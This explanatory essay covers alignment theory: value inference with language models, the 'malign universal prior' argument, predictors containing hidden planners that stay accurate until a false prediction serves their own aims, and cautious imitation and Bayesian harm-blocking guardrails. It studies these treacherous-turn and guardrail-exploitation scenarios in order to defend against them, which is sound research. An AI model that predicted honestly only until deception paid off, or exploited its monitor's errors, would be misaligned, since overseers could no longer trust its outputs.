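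Language models are another possible source, because they learn from text in which people often explain and criticise one another's actions. *Large language models can provide normative assumptions* reports what GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, answered when asked about someone who shouts insults at people. GPT-3 answered that this usually shows anger or frustration rather than a wish to help. When asked whether there could be an exception, it answered that the person might mean to help if the others had done something wrong. A commenter noted that the method works only when behaviour and goals are described in words, so something else has to turn what people do into suitable descriptions.

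This seems the most practical way to remove the perverse accounts of Ada, since a language model would surely rate tiredness as more plausible than a wish to do the worst possible thing. It is less clear that the model could choose between the two sensible accounts, which Ada's own colleagues might disagree about. Researchers would then test the system by checking whether the language model predicts what people would call a mistake, but people's judgements of mistakes vary with culture and with the wording of a question. Reward inference would therefore rest on predicted human judgements, much as approval prediction does.

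Christiano had mostly chosen to work with such judgements directly. He thought a system could probably learn how someone would answer when asked whether things seemed to be going well, and he looked for ways to use that ability to control AI. The answer can be wrong, but it is something the person says, so a system can learn to predict it without first separating the person's values from their mistakes.

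## What if a model predicts well in training and fails later?

Even a system that only has to predict what people say or do can be right for years and then fail badly. Its record covers only the situations that came up, and two models with identical records may make different predictions about the next situation.

A class broad enough to contain a good model of Ada also contains many models that match her so far and will fail later. A prior that favours short programs gives most of these very little weight, but it still includes models such as "follow Ada's rule until request 1,000,000, then approve everything". If the extra clause takes 40 bits, this model starts with about a trillionth of the weight of Ada's rule. Her first million answers don't change that ratio, because both models predict them equally well.

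A learner that averages its models' predictions can tolerate a few models that predict well in training and fail later. Each has too little weight to affect the average much, and it loses most of that weight soon after its predictions go wrong. The danger is greater when such a model's description is as short as a good model's, or shorter.

### The simplest model of a recording

Christiano's 2012 definition of a goal relies on the simplest model consistent with a recording of a person. In 2011, Christiano had warned about what such a model might turn out to be.

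A model might predict well without being a model of the person. If our universe follows simple, deterministic laws, the shortest program that reproduces the recording may describe the whole universe and then locate the person within it. This program would match the recording perfectly but contain no separate description of the person. That is a problem for the 2012 definition, which requires taking the person out of their real surroundings and giving them an unlimited computer.

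If an agent with far more computing power is simulating the person, the simplest model might also be a short program that describes that simulation and copies its output. The agent could then control the model's predictions by changing the simulated surroundings, without the simulated person noticing. Agents might even realise that someone is trying to specify their behaviour, and change it to influence the result. Changing the measure of simplicity might remove some of these hazards, but Christiano saw no ready way to remove them all.

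### Inhabitants of short programs

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* recounts Christiano's 2016 argument that Solomonoff's universal prior, which favours short programs, may be "malign".

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains the argument with the example of predicting what someone will type. One program simulates the person and the room, another the whole Earth, and a third the universe from its beginning. A fourth simulates a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours, and copies their result. The prior gives shorter programs more weight, regardless of how long they take to run. The starting conditions of a universe may be much easier to write down than the contents of a room, so a program that simulates the whole universe could be shorter than one that simulates only the room, even with instructions for finding the person. If the other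 universe has simpler laws than ours, the fourth program could be the shortest.

Xu invents a programming language to show how such a detour can save space. In this language, the programmer must type every letter ten times. The shortest way to write almost any long program is to type a single command this way and have it run the rest as ordinary Python. If the language had safety features that Python lacks, nearly all the shortest programs would bypass them.

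The inhabitants of a very simple universe could work out that their universe has a short description, and infer that what happens in it affects the predictions of anyone who uses the universal prior. If they wanted influence elsewhere, they could find out what such users are trying to predict and arrange for part of their universe to display the right answers. Their program would gain weight with every correct prediction. When a user faced an important decision, the inhabitants could display a false answer that served their aims. Unlike the model that switches rules at request 1,000,000, their program needs no extra bits to describe the switch, because the inhabitants form the plan as the program runs.

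They could also limit their predictions to certain users and decisions. Xu guesses that they might care about only one user in a million, or one in a billion, because only those users have a version of the prior that favours their universe. Perhaps one decision in a thousand would matter to them. By ignoring everything else, they could predict these cases as if their program had started with between a billion and a trillion times as much weight, an advantage of 30 to 40 bits.

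Xu also uses the Game of Life, in which simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off, to estimate how long their program would be. He thinks about 16 bytes might be enough for the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and a way of reading the output, though a more cautious range is 10 to 1,000 bytes. He thinks singling out an important decision that someone makes with the universal prior would take at least a million bytes, so the simple universe would be a tiny part of any program that predicts well. These are guesses, and the one about the starting pattern is the weakest, since nobody has shown that any pattern in an eight-by-eight square leads to intelligent life.

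### Could the inhabitants control the output?

*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* objects that the inhabitants could never find out which part of their universe the program reads. In the usual mathematical picture, the program writes its predictions on a tape, and nothing on the tape affects the simulated world. Suppose the program has 80 instructions for writing on the tape, and each might write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. This gives about 10^38 possibilities, and the inhabitants have no evidence favouring any of them. Blind guesses would rarely work, and reasonable beings wouldn't give up much for such a small chance of success.

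In the comments under *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano replied that honest programs have the same difficulty. A program that simulates our universe and reports what one camera on Earth records also needs complicated instructions for finding the camera, because the people who built it weren't trying to make it easy to find. Inhabitants of a simulated universe who wanted a program to read their signals could arrange clumps of matter the size of stars or perform experiments at energies that never occur naturally, and they could use many such channels at once. Christiano accepted that they would never learn whether this had worked.

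Not knowing which channel is involved is therefore not a decisive objection, because only the relative length of the two kinds of program matters. But Christiano's confidence depends on his judgement of which signals a short program would pick up, and neither side calculated this for even one simple universe.

The attack also takes computing power, because the inhabitants have to predict the user's decisions well enough to exploit them. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that they must do so with less computation than the user spends on the prior. One reply was that such gaps are common, since methods for the same task vary enormously in efficiency. Xu considers whether many universes whose inhabitants have different aims would cancel one another out. He thinks one simple universe might outweigh the rest, or several could in effect take turns.

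*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* accepts part of an argument that its author used to reject. The universal prior doesn't assume that its user is a computer or a living thing, so it allows for the observations coming from the inside of a star. An honest program therefore needs extra bits to point to a predictor on an inhabited planet. Inhabitants of another universe who want to influence decisions would look only at such places, so their program doesn't need most of those bits. But their universe must also be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have computing power to spare, and its inhabitants must care what happens in other universes.

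Their program should also lose weight whenever an important moment passes without the interference it predicts. Wei Dai suggested that the simulators could avoid this by stopping each simulation after they interfere and starting a new one from the latest state of the real world. The author still guesses that the prior probably isn't malign "in practice".

A commenter proposed limiting both the length and the running time of the programs. The bound on total prediction error still holds under this change, measured against the best program within those limits. Another commenter replied that a program with its own aims could still wait to make the one false prediction that would help it most, and a bound on total error doesn't prevent that.

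Nobody can run the universal prior, so the argument applies most directly to goals that exist only as definitions. It applies fully to Christiano's U, which chooses a model by simplicity alone, with no limit on computation. In another discussion, a participant thought the problem would affect realistic systems too, because an AI that reasons well might conclude that it is probably in a simulation. If it were inferring human values, the simulators could lead it to believe that the people it observes have quite different ones. Someone replied that the AI could ignore such possibilities, but then accepted that it is hard to specify formally which ones to ignore.

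### A planner inside the predictor

Although a neural network can't simulate a universe, it can learn to plan. Taylor therefore worried in 2016 that a fairly accurate predictor might produce a competent plan for the wrong aim. In training, its estimate of what the person wants may be close enough for its predictions to look good.

Suppose Ada wants low rent and short journeys for her staff when she plans office moves. In every past move, the cheapest building was also close to the station, so a system that models her as caring only about rent predicts all these moves correctly. Next time, the cheapest building is forty miles away, and the system produces an excellent plan for moving there. The quality of the plan probably makes it harder for people to notice the mistake before the lease is signed.

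Taylor feared that predictions made with a realistic amount of computing power might not be accurate enough to be safe. In the most extreme case she considered, the predictor contains a planner that has its own goals and predicts correctly except when a false prediction serves them. She saw some promise in having people supervise the steps of a system's planning as well as its final answer.

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, argued that a flexible learner that imitates a person and favours simple explanations should learn something close to the process behind the person's decisions, including planning. It probably won't learn that process exactly, so it might contain a planner with the wrong aims, which could seek power or resources to achieve them. Krueger also allowed that small mistakes in imitation might be fairly harmless.

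Michael Cohen didn't see how human-like planning toward roughly human aims could lead to disaster. Krueger was worried about *superhuman* planning, which is presumably simpler to describe than people's limited planning. Cohen replied that observation would quickly rule out a model of the person as a superhuman planner. For most aims, such a model predicts that the person will do something like take over the world, and the person doesn't. A model with human-like planning and a slightly wrong aim could fit many observations, but Cohen couldn't see how a model with dangerously powerful planning would.

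Krueger called this a very good argument but was undecided about how far it settled the matter. He was thinking of neural networks, which don't weigh every hypothesis from the start. A network might suddenly discover planning and only later learn how people's planning falls short, and it could be dangerous between those two steps.

Cohen's argument is convincing against the hypothesis that the *person* is a powerful planner. It doesn't cover Taylor's extreme case, in which the planner is part of the predictor and describes the person accurately because accuracy serves its aims for now. Such a predictor predicts that the person will behave normally, so normal behaviour is no evidence against it.

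### Acting only where the models agree

If observations can't remove every bad model, a system can still avoid relying on any single one. Taylor's worst-case rule for Ada's Friday requests had the same purpose, but it had to cover accounts of her preferences that no observation could rule out. The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* is cautious about models of behaviour, which a person's answers can correct. At each step it does the following:

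1. Rank the models by their current weight, and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
2. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it, and take the action with that probability.
3. Use whatever probability is left over to ask the person, who then chooses the action.

The three models of Ada from earlier illustrate this. After her first three answers, her actual rule had about 98.3 per cent of the weight, "cheap and reversible" had 1.6 per cent, and "cheap" had 0.04 per cent. With α at 0.0001, the system keeps all three. The next three columns show each model's probability that she approves, and the last three show what the system does.

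| Next request | "Cheap and reversible" | "Cheap" | Her actual rule | Approves alone | Rejects alone | Asks Ada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and reversible | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Urgent, reversible and expensive | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Cheap but irreversible | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Expensive and not urgent | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 |

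A system that followed the mixture would approve the urgent request 93 per cent of the time without asking, but this one nearly always asks. It is just as cautious about the cheap, irreversible request, although the only model that favours approval has 0.04 per cent of the weight. If Ada approves two more urgent, reversible, expensive requests, both wrong models fall below the threshold and the system then handles everything without asking.

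A model that predicts well in training and misleads the system later can do little harm under this procedure. As long as the system also keeps the right model, no other model can raise the probability that the system takes an action without asking above the person's own probability of taking it. A bad model can only lower that probability, which makes the system ask more often, and each answer that contradicts the bad model reduces its weight. The malign prior would still be a problem if its programs had so much weight that the right model fell below the threshold.

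### What the theorems promise

The guarantees hold in an environment that never resets. Earlier theory mostly assumed that an imitator could practise repeatedly from the same starting point. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda allow any environment and any way of choosing actions, provided that the class contains the true model of the person. The class can be infinite, as long as its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

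They prove that the chance of the true model ever dropping out of the kept set is at most α/*w*, where *w* is its prior weight. Ada's actual rule started with a weight of 0.1, so the chance is at most one in a thousand. They also limit how often the system asks. If *q* is the probability of asking at a given step and *A* is the number of possible actions, then

expected total of *q*³ over all steps ≤ *A* × (24/*w* + 12) / α³

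The system may keep asking forever, but it must ask less and less often. For Ada, the right-hand side is about 500 trillion, which is useless as an estimate of how often she would have to answer.

The paper's simulated example is much more encouraging. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients by specifying four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature a third of the time, two thirds of the time or always, which gives 531,441 possible models of the agent. A client leaves once the recommendations make some other pattern of preferences more than 100 times as likely as the right one. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked the agent an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, or about 4 per cent of the recommendations, and no client left. If all the models started with equal weight, the theorem's limit for this example is about 2 ×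 10^50.

Another theorem concerns unlikely events. It assumes that the environment is fair, meaning that an action has the same effects whether the person or the imitator chose it. If a disaster would be very unlikely with the person in charge throughout, the theorem gives an upper limit on its probability with the imitator in charge. This limit falls to zero as the first probability does, but extremely slowly. Over 1,000 of Ada's requests, the limit is uninformative unless the disaster would have had a probability of less than roughly one in 10^3,500,000 with Ada in charge.

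In easy cases, a simpler calculation gives a more useful figure. While the system keeps the right model, its overall probability of any action, including the times when it asks, is at most 1 + *q* times the person's. Ada rejects 5 per cent of urgent, reversible, expensive requests, and the system ends up with 9.5 per cent rejected, because it rejects some alone and she rejects some when asked. If the system met five requests with *q* at 0.9 and otherwise never needed to ask, it could make any disaster at most 1.9^5, or about 25, times as likely. That limit is reassuring if the disaster had a one-in-a-billion chance, but much less so if it had a 1 per cent chance, which could rise to about 25 per cent.

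### Blocking harmful actions

The same caution can protect people from a system that doesn't imitate anyone. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that estimates the probability that a proposed action causes harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high. The paper compares the problem to consulting a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence, without knowing which member is right. The others could outvote that member, but if even the most worried member thinks an action is safe enough, the member who is right does too.

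Suppose Ada's office may block any action with more than a 1 per cent chance of harm, and an AI proposes to pay suppliers automatically. Three theories about what would happen remain:

| | First theory | Second theory | Third theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current weight | 98% | 1.95% | 0.05% |
| Probability of harm | 0.1% | 1% | 90% |
| Weight × probability of harm | 0.098% | 0.02% | 0.045% |

Averaging the theories gives a 0.16 per cent chance of harm, so the office would allow the payments. One of the paper's rules uses the theory with the largest product in the bottom row, which here is the first. Under that theory the chance of harm is 0.1 per cent, so the office would again allow the payments. This rule is eventually safe if the observations are independent draws from a fixed source, because the true theory comes to dominate, but the theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed.

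The other main rule makes no such assumption. It keeps theories the same way the imitator does and uses the highest probability of harm that any kept theory gives. If α is less than *d* times the true theory's prior weight, there is a probability of at least 1 − *d* that this estimate never falls below the true probability of harm. With α at 0.0001, the rule keeps the third theory and blocks the payments.

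Keeping several theories also helps when the records of harm might be false. The theories "harm occurred" and "the system recorded harm" make the same predictions while the records are accurate, so accurate data can't favour the first over the second. A guardrail that keeps both can block the first attempt to tamper with the records if tampering is harmful under the "harm occurred" theory.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a game with ten possible actions and an unknown rule for their rewards. An action with too high a reward caused an explosion and ended the game. The class had at most 1,024 theories and always included the true one. With a low α, the cautious guardrail blocked almost everything, which prevented most explosions but kept the total reward very low. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as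 well as averaging the theories, and sometimes led to both more explosions and less reward. The cautious guardrail has the stronger theorem, but it showed no clear practical advantage even under these ideal conditions.

One difficulty is that small risks add up. Even a guardrail using the true theory allowed many explosions when it permitted actions with a risk of up to 10 per cent, because 25 actions that each carry a 10 per cent risk have a 93 per cent chance of causing at least one. But a stricter limit makes false alarms a bigger problem. Some simple theories may keep classifying harmless actions as harmful no matter how much data the system has, and the paper suggests that a human mentor could demonstrate which actions are safe.

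*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) takes this line of work further by proposing a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions, with explicit uncertainty, instead of pursuing goals. It could serve as a guardrail for other AI systems.

### The price of caution

Both methods depend on the true model being in the class. In the earlier case of the new suppliers, Ada's old rule ends up with nearly all the weight, so it is the only model the system keeps. With no other model to compare it with, the system stops asking Ada and approves 95 per cent of the new suppliers' requests that fit the rule. It can't learn from these mistakes, because it updates its weights only when Ada makes the choice. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda think it plausible that the imitator would still avoid bad events if the closest model in the class gives them a low probability, but here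 the closest model is the one that approves the requests.

A wider class makes this less likely, but it also reduces the prior weight of the true model, so α has to be lowered too. If describing Ada took one more bit, her model would start with half the weight. Halving both that weight and α would multiply the limit on asking by 16. If the programmers set α too high, the true model may drop out, and if they set it too low, the system may ask about almost everything.

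A practical remedy is to let the person make all the decisions for a while before the imitator takes over. If each decision rules out models with half the remaining weight, twenty decisions multiply the true model's weight by about a million. But if each wrong model differs from the true one in only a single situation, each decision removes very little weight.

Computation may be the hardest limit. The system has to find every model that should be kept, including those with a ten-thousandth of the weight, and nobody can do this exactly for large neural networks. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a network to estimate the necessary probabilities, but they warn that the AI proposing the actions might learn to exploit the network's errors.

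A less demanding approximation is to train several imitators and ask the person when the imitators disagree. Menda and colleagues found that this made the imitator more robust, though their experiments could restart after a failure. A few networks trained on the same data could easily share a mistake, and then the system wouldn't ask.
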